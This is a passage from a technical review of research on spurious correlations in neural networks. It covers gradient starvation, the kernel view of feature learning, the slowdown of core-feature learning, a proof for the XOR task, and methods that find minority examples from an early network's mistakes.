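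spurious bit: (p − ½) · |ξ_{s−1} − ξ_{s+1}|

core bit: ½ · |ξ_{c−1} − ξ_{c+1}|

The ratio of the spurious gap to the core gap is proportional to (2p − 1) · n^((c−s)/2), where n is the total number of bits. The correlation of the spurious feature affects this ratio only through the factor 2p − 1. Complexity has a much larger effect because ξ_k shrinks by a factor roughly proportional to n each time k increases by 2, which makes the ratio exponential in the difference in complexity, c − s.

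For example, take 51 bits and a spurious parity of 2 bits. The exact values of ξ_k give the following ratios.

| Core parity | p = 0.60 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 bits | 9.4 | 23.5 | 42.3 |
| 6 bits | 141 | 353 | 635 |

Raising p from 0.75 to 0.95 multiplies the ratio of the spurious gradient to the core gradient by 1.8, while adding two bits to a 2-bit core parity multiplies it by 47. The spurious gradient is always smaller when both features have two bits, but when the core feature has four, it is larger once p exceeds 0.511. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this kind of threshold partly explains why, in their experiments, the time to learn the core feature barely changed at low correlations and rose sharply at higher ones.

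The formula describes only the first gradient. Qiu and colleagues do not attempt a proof that covers all of training. Earlier proofs of that kind were only for two-bit parities without a spurious feature. Parity is also an extreme case, because learning some of its bits does not help at all until the network has learned the rest.

The experiments therefore also include "staircase" functions, which give the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on. For the bits +1, −1 and −1, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the result is +1. The first bit alone predicts the result better than chance, and a network can add the longer products one at a time. Training time grows polynomially with the number of bits for a staircase, but exponentially for a parity, so the exponential advantage in the table may not apply to features that a network can learn in stages.

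### The kernel view

The kernel analysis of Lim and colleagues covers the whole of training instead of just the first step. It uses the eigenvectors of the neural tangent kernel, which are patterns of outputs across the training examples that the kernel rescales without mixing. For an extremely wide network trained with squared loss, the error along eigenvector i after time t has shrunk by a factor of

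e^(−ηλᵢt)

where λᵢ is its eigenvalue. The network therefore fits patterns with large eigenvalues first.

In a linear network trained on clusters with perpendicular centres, the direction of cluster k has the eigenvalue V + π_k‖μ_k‖², where V is the average variance within clusters, π_k is the cluster's share of the data and μ_k is its centre. A stronger correlation moves examples from the minority clusters to the majority clusters, which increases the majority eigenvalues. In the earlier example with majority shares of 47.5% and minority shares of 2.5%, the network fits a majority direction 4.6 times as fast as a minority direction at V = 0.1, and 18 times as fast at V = 0.001.

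But the final weights in that example are almost equal at V = 0.001, where the speeds differ most. So if training runs long enough, a large difference in speed doesn't necessarily lead to a large difference in the trained network.

Groups with perpendicular centres share no core feature, but in the two-number input they do. The kernel for the two-number input has two nonzero eigenvalues. For b_c = 1 and b_s = 1.5, the eigenvalues divided by the number of examples are given below.

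| p | Larger eigenvalue | Smaller eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 3.11 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 3.22 | 0.03 |

At p = 0.95, the direction with the larger eigenvalue combines both features, but the spurious feature contributes 2.3 times as much to the output as the core feature. A classifier that has learned only this direction gets the majority right and the minority wrong. It must also learn the other direction to get the minority right, and it does so 23 times more slowly. This is one source of the delay in learning the core feature.

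Lim and colleagues also measure how closely a set of labels matches the directions that a network learns fastest. They call this measure availability. For labels g and kernel matrix K, it is

A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² · ‖K‖)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. When they increased the correlation between the shortcut labels and the true labels, the availability of the shortcut labels rose. Unlike the availability of Hermann and colleagues, which does not depend on predictivity, this measure reflects both the ease of extracting a feature and its correlation with the label.

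In the two-number example, increasing p from 0.5 to 0.95 raises the availability of the spurious labels from 0.91 to 0.98 and that of the true labels from 0.41 to 0.91. The two sets of labels become more alike as p increases, so any direction that fits one also fits the other better. The rise for the spurious labels therefore does not show that the spurious feature's advantage over the core feature grew.

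A network's starting weights can matter more than the correlation. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats on images where 95% of the cats but only 5% of the dogs were dark. Without pretraining, the labels based on colour had higher availability than the true labels both early and late in training, and the network relied on colour. With pretraining on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats, the true labels had higher availability throughout, and the network relied more on species.

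A network also doesn't always end up using the feature it learns first. In another experiment, Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a ResNet-18 without pretraining. The network began by classifying every image as a landbird, which is correct for about 78% of the training images by their count. At that stage, its predictions matched the true labels better than the backgrounds. By the end of training, its test predictions matched the backgrounds better than the labels. The backgrounds agree with the labels on 95% of the training images, and Lim and colleagues suspect this stronger correlation is the reason for the change.

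## How a learned spurious feature slows the core feature

The network learns the core feature more slowly once it classifies most examples correctly using the spurious feature, because examples it already classifies confidently have little effect on the weights.

### Gradient starvation

The slope of the logistic loss determines how strongly an example pulls on the weights. At margin m, the size of this pull is

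g(m) = 1/(1 + e^m)

which is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.12 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. Suppose that p = 0.95, that the core feature always agrees with the label, and that the network has so far learned only the spurious feature, which contributes v to the size of the output. The majority then has a margin of v and the minority a margin of −v. Both groups pull the core weight in the same direction, so the push on it is the sum of their pulls. They pull the spurious weight in opposite directions, so the push on it is the difference.

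| v | Majority's pull | Minority's pull | Push on core | Push on spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.255 | 0.037 | 0.292 | 0.219 |
| 2 | 0.113 | 0.044 | 0.157 | 0.069 |
| 2.94 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.095 | 0 |

When v reaches 2.94, the spurious weight stops growing and the push on the core weight has fallen to 19% of its starting value. The minority examples cannot make up for the loss because they are only 5% of the data. Each misclassified one pushes almost twice as hard as it did at the start, but no example's push can exceed 1, so together they can supply at most a tenth of the original push.

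In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In their description, the most common features in a dataset prevent a network from learning rarer ones that are just as informative. They also solved the training dynamics exactly for a two-layer ReLU network trained on data in which each class consists of copies of a single input. The time the network needs to reach a given confidence on a class is roughly inversely proportional to the class's share of the data and to the length of its input vector. If 80% of the examples belong to one of two classes and the input vectors are equally long, the network learns that class about four times as fast as the other.

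This solution assumes that the two classes activate separate neurons, so learning one class cannot slow the other. It explains differences in speed but not competition between features. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, analyse the competition itself, using the neural tangent kernel of very wide networks. If training minimises the summed logistic loss plus a weight decay penalty of strength λ, the final margins satisfy

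mᵢ = (1/λ) · Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ · g(mⱼ)

where Kᵢⱼ measures how much a training step on example j raises the margin of example i. When a strong feature raises the margin of example j, g(mⱼ) falls, and the example contributes less to every other feature it contains.

In this theory, a feature is an eigenvector of K and its strength is the eigenvalue. One feature starves another if increasing the strength of the first lowers the network's final response to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one if they overlap slightly, so that each example contains mostly one feature and a little of the other.

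An eigenvector can mix the bird with the background, as in the two-number input, so the theorem does not apply directly to core and spurious features. But the same pattern appears when we train a linear classifier on the two-number input with p = 0.95, a core feature of size 1 and a penalty of 0.05 times the squared length of the weights. Without a spurious feature, the trained classifier's core feature contributes 1.63 to the output. Adding a spurious feature of size 1 lowers this to 1.25, and doubling the spurious feature's size lowers it to 1.01.

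Pezeshki and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network, a ReLU network with 500 hidden units, to separate two classes of points in a plane. In the first arrangement of the points, no straight line separated the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes by a small margin. Trained on these points, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, a different optimiser and several other standard changes did not make it learn the curved boundary.

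Gradient starvation is harmful only if the dominant feature no longer predicts the label on new data. If it still does, starvation can prevent overfitting by keeping the network from learning weaker features. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why neural networks generalise well.

### Spectral decoupling

The remedy that Pezeshki and colleagues propose is spectral decoupling, the penalty on squared outputs that Puli and colleagues later used for margin control. It replaces weight decay with (λ/2) · f(x)², which changes the condition for the final margins to

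mᵢ = g(mᵢ)/λ

The equation no longer contains the kernel, so each example's final margin no longer depends on how well the network fits the others. All examples have the same target margin, which is 1.18 at λ = 0.2, as in the earlier discussion of margin control. Once a majority example's margin passes this target, its effect on training reverses, which limits how far the spurious feature can grow.

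In the experiment with points in a plane, the network trained with the penalty learned a curved boundary with a larger margin, even though a straight line could separate the classes.

The equation for the margins assumes that the network can set the output for every training example independently. Such a network could also bring the minority examples to the target by memorising them, without learning the core feature. Puli and colleagues prove that equal margins imply reliance on the core feature alone, but only for a linear classifier with fewer weights than examples, which lacks this flexibility. Spectral decoupling therefore removes one cause of slow learning but does not guarantee that the network will rely on the core feature instead of the spurious one.

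### The factor 4p(1 − p)

How much a learned spurious feature slows the core feature depends on p. Qiu and colleagues calculate the slowdown for a network with two parts, one that has finished learning the spurious feature and one that has learned almost nothing.

If the first part can use only the spurious feature, its loss is lowest when its output has size log(p/(1 − p)), which is the log-odds weight from the analysis of ERM. At that output, g is 1 − p for every majority example and p for every minority example. The push on the core feature is therefore

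p · (1 − p) + (1 − p) · p = 2p(1 − p)

Before training, or with an uncorrelated spurious feature, the push is 1/2. Dividing one by the other gives the slowdown factor, 4p(1 − p).

The two terms in the sum are equal, so the majority and the minority contribute equally, as they would in a balanced dataset. Qiu and colleagues prove that if the core and spurious features are each evenly split between +1 and −1, the whole gradient in the untrained part of the network points in the same direction as it would on balanced data and is 4p(1 − p) times as long. At this stage, the spurious feature slows learning of the core feature without changing the gradient's direction. At p = 0.99, the effect is the same as training on balanced data with a step size 25 times smaller.

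The slowdown eases as the network learns the core feature. Suppose the core feature already contributes u to every margin and the spurious part readjusts to minimise the loss. The push on the core feature, as a fraction of the push at the same u with p = 0.5, is then 4p(1 − p) at u = 0 and approaches 2√(p(1 − p)) as u grows.

| p | Factor at the start, 4p(1 − p) | Training time at that factor | Factor late in training, 2√(p(1 − p)) |
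|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.04× | 0.98 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.3× | 0.87 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.6× | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.36 | 2.8× | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 5.3× | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 25× | 0.20 |

The third column shows how many times longer training would take if the factor stayed at its starting value, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. At p = 0.95, for example, the factor has risen from 0.19 to 0.37 by the time the core feature contributes 2.

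The spurious feature's complexity affects how long the slowdown lasts, although it does not appear in the formula. A simple spurious feature reduces the gradient on the core feature to 2p(1 − p) early in training, so the network has to learn most of the core feature under the reduced gradient. If the spurious feature takes nearly as long to learn as the core feature, the network makes more progress on the core feature before the gradient shrinks.

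Balancing the data speeds up learning. In the formula, discarding majority examples until p falls from 0.95 to 0.75 raises the factor from 0.19 to 0.75. But this removes 80% of the training set, which is a serious loss when data is scarce.

Qiu and colleagues identify a second problem, which is that neurons that learn the spurious feature can become unable to help with the core feature later. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that a neuron gets no gradient towards the core bits if its weight on each spurious bit is larger than all its core weights combined. In a small network, too few other neurons may be left to learn the core feature at all.

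### Learning times in the Boolean experiments

Qiu and colleagues measured the slowdown with parity functions, which their theory covers, and with staircase functions. They trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on a stream of new examples, so it could not memorise a fixed training set. They counted the epochs, here blocks of 10,000 examples, until the network's predictions reached a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature on balanced data (97.5% accuracy). The baseline was the count at p = 0.5, and most comparisons use 30 runs of each experiment.

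Simpler spurious features delayed learning of the core feature more, as expected from the argument about timing, but even spurious features almost as complex as the core one caused some delay. The pattern was clearer for staircases than for parities, whose learning times varied widely between runs when both p and the complexity of the spurious feature were high.

Raising p had little effect up to about 0.8. Beyond that, the number of epochs rose steeply, and parities with p above 0.9 converged much more slowly once the network had begun to learn the core feature. Besides the threshold in the initial gradients, Qiu and colleagues suggest a second reason for this sudden rise: what the spurious neurons have learned is harder for gradient descent to undo when p is high.

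A threshold may not be needed to explain the result. The factor 4p(1 − p) changes smoothly, yet it implies that training time rises from 1× at p = 0.5 to only 1.6× at p = 0.8, and then to 25× at p = 0.99. A plot of these times would also look flat at first and steep later. The formula matches the shape of the measured curve, but it cannot predict the total delay by itself, because part of the training happens before the network has fully learned the spurious feature and part happens after the core feature has begun to contribute.

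Even at p = 0.99, the network eventually learned the core function perfectly, as one would expect if the gradient for the core feature is small but still points in the right direction. With unlimited new examples, the spurious feature therefore lengthens training.

With a limited training set, a network may never fully learn the core feature. When Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 20,000 examples of the parity task, many runs ended with a low core correlation, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. A stronger spurious correlation also lowered the final performance on 40,000 parity examples and on a limited staircase dataset. This is probably because the network memorises the minority examples. Once it has fitted them individually, they too stop contributing to the gradient, and a partly learned core feature stops improving.

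Image experiments gave similar results. Qiu and colleagues paired photographs of trucks and automobiles, the core feature, with three spurious features of increasing difficulty: handwritten zeros and ones, handwritten sevens and nines, and pictures of dresses and coats. At p = 0.95, the harder spurious features reduced final performance less. In a more demanding version, the network had to tell cats from dogs, with trucks and automobiles as the spurious feature. Although trucks and automobiles are hard to tell apart, they still interfered significantly with learning to tell cats from dogs.

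Pretrained networks were much less sensitive to the complexity of the spurious feature and to p. This fits the mechanism, because starvation slows the learning of new features, and a network pretrained on ImageNet already has many of the features it needs to recognise animals and vehicles. On Waterbirds, by contrast, a network with random starting weights failed to learn the core feature at all.

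### A proof for the XOR task

The factor 4p(1 − p) applies to a network that has learned only the spurious feature. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that training can reach such a state from random starting weights, and that the core feature can then stay suppressed for most of the run.

Each input in their task has d bits, coded as ±1. The label is +1 if the first two bits differ and −1 if they are the same. The third bit is the spurious feature, which agrees with the label at rate p. The remaining d − 3 bits are random. LaBonte and Muthukumar write λ for the minority's share, which is 1 − p.

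The network has two layers of weights, and SGD trains both on new batches of examples. Each hidden neuron has a vector of input weights and a single output weight a. Four neurons are enough to compute the label from the first two bits:

f(x) = ½ · (|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|)

Computing each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, one for positive and one for negative values. A neuron with a positive output weight should therefore respond to the difference x₁ − x₂, and one with a negative output weight to the sum x₁ + x₂. A neuron's core weight, w_c, is the length of the component of its input weights in the useful direction. Its spurious weight, w_s, is its input weight on the third bit.

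**Sign alignment.** In the first phase, every neuron's spurious weight comes to match the sign of its output weight. A neuron with a positive output weight then responds more strongly when the third bit is +1, which pushes the prediction towards +1. Because the starting weights are random, the two weights have opposite signs in some neurons, but gradient descent corrects this quickly. The phase lasts a number of steps proportional to √(log d/d)/η, where d is the input length and η is the step size, so it is shorter for longer inputs.

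**Exponential growth of the spurious feature.** Once the signs match, a larger spurious weight leads to a larger output weight and vice versa. Up to constant factors, each step changes the spurious weight by

η · (|w_s| + θ)

where θ is the length of each neuron's starting weight vector. Growth of this kind is exponential. The gradient behind it is proportional to p − ½, so a stronger correlation makes it faster.

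The core weight can grow exponentially too, but its equivalent of θ is smaller by a factor of about √d, because a neuron can detect the third bit directly, whereas the first two bits predict the label only in combination. Nothing suppresses the core feature at this stage, but the spurious one gets a large head start. After a number of steps proportional to log(log d)/η, the network's prediction on nearly every input is the third bit.

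**Suppression of the core feature.** The last phase takes up most of the training run. The majority examples now have a margin of about M and the minority examples a margin of about −M, where M is the average squared spurious weight. The spurious weight changes at each step by about

η · w_s · [p · g(M) − (1 − p) · g(−M)]

The expression in brackets is the push on the spurious feature from the first table in this section. It becomes zero when M reaches log(p/(1 − p)), the output size that Qiu and colleagues assume for a fully learned spurious feature. Meanwhile, the core weight's growth rate falls in proportion to e^(−M) or faster, because the majority examples already have large margins.

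The proof needs M to keep growing throughout this phase, so log(p/(1 − p)) must stay out of reach. LaBonte and Muthukumar ensure this by assuming that the minority's share becomes much smaller than 1/log d as the number of bits grows. In other words, p has to approach 1. Their theorem also requires a small step size, small starting weights, a sufficiently wide network and large batches. Under these conditions, and with probability at least 1 − d^(−C) for a large constant C, the trained network satisfies

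accuracy on the majority ≥ 1 − d^(−C)

accuracy on the minority ≤ d^(−C)

Minority accuracy therefore tends to 0 as the number of bits grows.

Glasgow had already proved that the same kind of network learns XOR without a spurious feature in about log(d)/η steps, using only slightly more than d examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that a similar number of steps and examples is not enough when a spurious feature predicts the label almost perfectly. Their theorem does not rule out that the network would learn XOR if training continued. The comparison with Glasgow's result is also not exact, because their proof covers slightly fewer steps unless the starting weights are very small, and such small weights make XOR itself slower to learn.

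The theory predicts that the network learns the spurious feature first for any constant p above 0.5, and the first two phases do not require p to approach 1. The long suppression occurs only when p is close to 1.

Simulations with 100 bits show all three phases at p = 0.9. At lower values of p, the spurious weights grow and then shrink, and several neurons begin to learn XOR after about 500 steps. The minority's average margin, which stays strongly negative when the correlation is strong, then improves until the network classifies both groups perfectly. The theorem is therefore compatible with the Boolean experiments, even though minority accuracy ends near zero in the theorem and the network fully learns the core feature in the experiments.

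### How long the core feature takes to catch up

For constant p, LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate the delay with a simplified model of a single neuron. Its output weight always has the same size as its spurious weight, which is approximately true in the last phase of the proof. The majority margin is then w_s(w_c + w_s) and the minority margin w_s(w_c − w_s). If time τ is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, the weights change as follows:

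dw_c/dτ = w_s² · w_c · [p · g(m_maj) + (1 − p) · g(m_min)]

dw_s/dτ = w_s · [p · g(m_maj) − (1 − p) · g(m_min)]

The brackets contain the sum and the difference of the two groups' pulls. While the core weight is small, the spurious weight settles where the difference is zero, at w_s² = log(p/(1 − p)). The sum is then 2p(1 − p), as in the calculation by Qiu and colleagues, and the core weight grows exponentially at the rate

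R = 2p(1 − p) · log(p/(1 − p))

The crossing time is when the core weight becomes as large as the spurious one:

τ* = log(√(log(p/(1 − p)))/w_c(0)) / R

Here w_c(0) is the core weight at the start. With a value of 0.01, the formula gives the following results.

| p | Growth rate R | Crossing time τ* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.19 | 21.3 |
| 0.82 | 0.45 | 10.8 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 12.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.28 | 18.4 |
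| 0.99 | 0.09 | 59.0 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 404 |

At a step size of 0.05, the core feature would catch up after about 250 steps at p = 0.90 and about 1,200 at p = 0.99. Both counts start after the spurious weight has settled. If the spurious weight also starts at 0.01, it takes roughly another 12 time units to settle at p = 0.90 and 11 at p = 0.99. A stronger correlation therefore slows learning of the core feature much more than it speeds up learning of the spurious one.

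Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 makes the crossing time 4.7 times as long, although the factor 4p(1 − p) falls to a ninth of its value. The crossing time grows less than ninefold mainly because the neuron's output weight is larger at p = 0.99, which amplifies the gradient for the core weight.

The same assumption makes the formula misleading for weak correlations. Its growth rate peaks near p = 0.82 and falls to zero at p = 0.5, even though Glasgow's theorem shows that a network can learn XOR without a spurious feature. The rate falls to zero only because the model ties the output weight to the spurious weight. When the third bit is useless, both weights shrink to zero, so the neuron's output no longer carries any information about the first two bits. In a real network, the output weight can grow with the core weight instead. The crossing time is therefore a useful guide only when the correlation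 is strong.

Even then it describes only one neuron, and it leaves out how the growing core weight changes the margins shortly before the crossing. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave open the proof for a full network at constant p. They expect it to need new techniques, because the margins within each group no longer cluster around a single value when the correlation is weaker.

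## What the trained network contains, and whether the features are learned in separate stages

A network that eventually learns the core feature, as in the Boolean experiments of Qiu and colleagues, may still retain the spurious one.

### Two groups of neurons

With Boolean inputs, each input weight of a hidden neuron belongs to a known bit, so the weights show which bits the neuron responds to. Qiu and colleagues examined two-layer networks trained at p = 0.9, some on parities (4 spurious bits and 10 core bits) and some on staircase functions (7 and 14 bits). Late in training, the neurons fell into two groups: spurious neurons, with larger weights on the spurious bits, and core neurons, with larger weights on the core bits. Almost all the spurious neurons continued to weight the spurious bits more heavily. The core neurons were those whose weights on the spurious bits had not jumped at the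 start of training, and their weights on the core bits grew gradually.

A four-layer network trained on a staircase task divided in a similar way. Qiu and colleagues classified its neurons as core or spurious, layer by layer from the input, and found that each type relied mainly on neurons of the same type in the layer below.

The XOR simulations in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* show the same split, and the core group is larger when the correlation is weaker. Nobody has proved that training must produce this split. Qiu and colleagues expect that proving the two groups stay separate would be especially hard.

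### Persistence and fading

When p was high, a new linear classifier could still decode the spurious feature after the network had trained for a long time, and the spurious neurons kept large weights in both layers. Regularisation did not change this. When p was about 0.6, the decoded spurious correlation and the weights of the spurious neurons both fell as the network learned the core feature.

To explain the persistence, Qiu and colleagues consider a network that has partly learned the core feature. Suppose that the core neurons contribute u to every margin, and that the spurious neurons add v to margins in the majority and subtract v in the minority. The average loss is

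L = p · log(1 + e^(−(u + v))) + (1 − p) · log(1 + e^(−(u − v)))

For any fixed u, one value of v minimises this loss, and that value is positive when p is above 0.5. This is because a small increase in v from 0 lowers the loss from the majority more than it raises the loss from the minority.

| p | Best v at u = 0 | At u = 2 | At u = 4 | Limit for large u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
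| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.28 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.75 | 1.51 | 1.47 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.92 | 2.39 | 2.30 |

In Qiu and colleagues' formula, the best v tends to ½ · log(p/(1 − p)), half the log-odds, as u grows without limit. The spurious weight settled at the same value in the two-input linear task. Qiu and colleagues instead state that the limit is zero, and they attribute persistence to real training stopping at a finite u. The case for persistence is stronger than they claim, because even unlimited training would not make zero the best value. When u is very large, the loss also becomes almost flat, so gradient descent barely changes v.

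The formula explains less well why the spurious feature fades near p = 0.6. The best v halves at every p, so its relative decline is the same at 0.6 as at 0.99. The formula predicts a small spurious output at p = 0.6, but a new classifier could still decode the feature if the hidden neurons still represented it. The drop in decoded correlation suggests that the hidden neurons changed too, contrary to the argument's assumption that their response to the spurious feature keeps the same form. In the XOR simulations, the spurious weights that shrank at weaker correlations did not disappear.

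The surviving spurious neurons still affect the network's predictions. In the parity task, the average last-layer weight was 0.97 for spurious neurons and 1.53 for core neurons. In the staircase task, the averages were 0.77 and 1.38. Last-layer retraining can reduce the spurious weights.

### Looking for the split in image networks

In an image network, a neuron's input weights don't directly reveal whether it encodes the bird or the background, so Qiu and colleagues tested this indirectly. They retrained the last layer on balanced data, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious feature. They then counted the neurons whose weights exceeded a threshold in each retrained layer, and those whose weights exceeded it in both.

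On Waterbirds, 135 neurons passed the threshold for the bird, 72 passed it for the background, and 6 passed both. On CelebA the counts were 149 and 134, with 12 in common. On images that joined a photograph to an item from a second dataset, the counts were 86 and 81, with 5 in common. Qiu and colleagues take the small overlaps as a sign that the network represents the two features separately.

However, chance alone would produce similarly small overlaps. By the same threshold, 1,622 neurons were active in the original last layer on Waterbirds and 1,449 on CelebA. Two sets of the observed sizes, drawn at random from these neurons, would share about 6 neurons on Waterbirds and 14 on CelebA, almost exactly as many as the test found.

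Qiu and colleagues also set the weights of the shared neurons to zero. The decoded core correlation fell from 0.834 to 0.779 on Waterbirds, from 0.814 to 0.792 on CelebA and from 0.804 to 0.800 on the joined images. These small drops show that the new classifiers did not depend heavily on the shared neurons. But without a comparison to removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons, the drops are only weak evidence about whether the shared neurons are special.

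Another problem is that a large weight shows only that a classifier uses a neuron, and the neuron may respond mainly to a different feature. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the representation and the hard feature only about 5%, although a linear classifier had to read out both. Even the neurons that carried information about the hard feature tended to respond more to the easy one. A neuron that a classifier uses to identify the bird could therefore respond more strongly to the background.

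*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that these imbalances depend on how common a feature is and when the network learns it, as well as on its complexity. The evidence for separate groups of neurons is therefore much stronger for Boolean data than for photographs.

### The ignored half of MNIST-CIFAR

Networks trained on MNIST-CIFAR predict from the digit and ignore the photograph, but their hidden layers could still contain information about it. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, investigated this using the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

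W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each vᵢ is a pattern in the layer's input, uᵢ is the layer's response to that pattern, and σᵢ is the strength of the response. Yunis treats the patterns with the largest σᵢ as the network's most important features and trains a series of networks that cannot reuse them.

The first round is ordinary training of a four-layer fully connected network. Yunis then stores the top three input patterns from each weight matrix, resets the weights and trains again on the same data. If the columns of V are the stored patterns for a layer, each gradient G for that layer becomes

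G(I − VVᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. The weights go through the same projection, so the layer cannot respond to any stored pattern. Each round adds three more patterns per matrix to the blocked set.

In the early rounds, swapping the digit for one from the other class produced almost 100% error, while swapping the photograph changed almost nothing. The two strongest patterns in the first layer of the first network were digit detectors, with little signal in the photograph half. Later networks relied on finer details of the digits and then on the photograph, at which point swapping the photograph produced more than 70% error. Training error was close to zero in every round, but validation error rose as the networks had to use harder features.

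The later rounds prove that a network can learn to use the photograph when it cannot use the simplest digit patterns, but not that an ordinary network already encodes the photograph. The closest evidence is a linear classifier that Yunis trained to tell cars from trucks using the combined middle-layer activations of five networks. It reached 65.1% accuracy with networks from early rounds and 69.3% with networks from late rounds, compared with 50% for guessing.

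The early networks may therefore retain some information about the photograph. But Yunis warns that both figures are probably too high, because the classifier's capacity is close to that of the original network. An untrained network would be a useful comparison, since even random layers pass on some information about their input. The difference between early and late networks is also uncertain, because the late ones have a reported spread of 3.9 points.

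The lack of photograph patterns among the strongest directions also doesn't settle whether the network represents them, because a method that inspects only those directions can miss a feature in the weaker ones. In the network that *Representation biases* describes, the directions with the most variance separated examples by the easy feature and showed little sign of the hard one, even though the network represented both.

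Blocking the top patterns worked better than two alternatives. In the first, Yunis treated each gradient as one long list of numbers and removed the stored directions from it. The networks did not learn the photograph, because such a list has so many possible directions that a network can easily find a new one without learning a new feature. The second alternative, ordinary training with the Muon optimiser, did not make networks use the photograph either.

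The method made little difference in larger networks. Yunis trained ResNet-18 ensembles on small ImageNet images and tested their representations on another dataset with 100 classes. An ensemble built by blocking patterns scored 30.4%, compared with 29.8% for one whose members differed only in their random starting weights. This is probably because later networks learned the same features in a rearranged form, which the method counts as new patterns.

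### Whether the spurious feature comes first

If networks learned the spurious feature completely before starting on the core feature, we could identify the minority examples from an early network's mistakes. Networks trained on parity data come close to learning in this order. At p = 0.9, the network's correlation with the spurious parity rises sharply early in training, when the network has learned almost nothing about the core parity.

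Qiu and colleagues found that the network fits staircase functions from the simplest terms to the most complex, so it can learn the first terms of the core function while it is still learning the spurious one. In their hardest staircase dataset, the spurious function has 10 bits, the core function has 14, and p is 0.9. The first bit of either function has a correlation of about 0.2 with the label, so the spurious feature has almost no head start, whereas in the parity task the simpler feature can have a large one.

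LaBonte and Muthukumar also conclude from their XOR analysis that learning may not divide into a spurious stage and a core stage, because both features grow from the start.

Pretraining makes the stages even less distinct, because a pretrained network often represents the core feature well before fine-tuning starts. Fine-tuning may then do more to change how much weight that feature gets than to teach the network the feature.

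### Finding minority examples from early mistakes

Several methods for data without group labels depend on the network learning the spurious feature first. Just Train Twice (Liu et al., 2021) trains one network briefly, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first misclassified. SPARE (Yang et al., 2023) uses a network from early in training to divide the examples into groups, then gives more weight to the smaller groups.

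To test these methods, Qiu and colleagues compared the examples that each method selected, A, with the true minority, B. Their main measure was the Jaccard index:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no examples. They also calculated a containment score, |A ∩ B| / |A|, which is the share of selected examples that belong to the minority.

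When p is high, even a low error rate on the majority sharply lowers the Jaccard index, J. Suppose a training set has 2,000 examples, 100 of them in the minority. If an early network misclassifies the whole minority and 5% of the majority, Just Train Twice selects 195 examples and J is 100/195, or 0.51. If the network has also begun to learn the core feature and gets 30 minority examples right, J falls to 70/195, or 0.36. A spurious feature that is hard to learn can lower J in both ways, because the network still makes mistakes on the majority while it is learning the core feature.

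Qiu and colleagues paused the first network after every epoch and applied both methods. The methods identified the minority on data where the spurious feature was much easier than the core feature and the network learned it early, such as their parity data. They place Waterbirds, coloured digits and the usual joined images in the same category.

The methods failed on two harder datasets: the staircase dataset with 10 and 14 bits, limited to 60,000 examples, and the set of cats and dogs joined to trucks and automobiles, with p = 0.95. The highest Jaccard index stayed below 0.5 on both, no matter when Qiu and colleagues stopped training the first network.

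They then trained second networks using the best selection from any epoch. These networks had a worst-group accuracy of 42% on the staircase data and 53% on the joined images, no better than the first networks. Networks trained without a spurious correlation reached core correlations of 0.76 and 0.70, equivalent to 88% and 85% accuracy on balanced data, so the tasks were learnable.

Qiu and colleagues built both datasets to challenge the assumption, so these results do not show how often it fails in practice. But the methods also identified minority groups poorly on all the natural datasets tested. Qiu and colleagues suggest that such data violate the Boolean model's assumptions in other ways. In MultiNLI and CivilComments, for instance, removing a negative word can change the meaning of the whole sentence, so the core and spurious features are not separate. Even people may disagree about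 the right label in these datasets.

Selecting the examples with the highest loss avoids dividing the data into groups. Qiu and colleagues found that minority examples tended to rank near the top, but someone still has to choose how many to select. Their evaluation used the true size of the minority, which would be unknown in practice. Choosing when to stop the first network and how much extra weight to give the selected examples also usually requires validation data with group labels.

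Newer methods still rely on the spurious feature coming first. Fazla and Hashemi deliberately strengthen the first network's bias by giving each example a new weight after every epoch:

weight = exp(−loss/median loss)

An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with three times the median loss gets 0.05. If the network has learned mainly the spurious feature, the majority examples have low losses, so they dominate the next epoch. Fazla and Hashemi then freeze this network and train a second one on what the first has not explained. They select training data using separate difficulty scores from the two networks.

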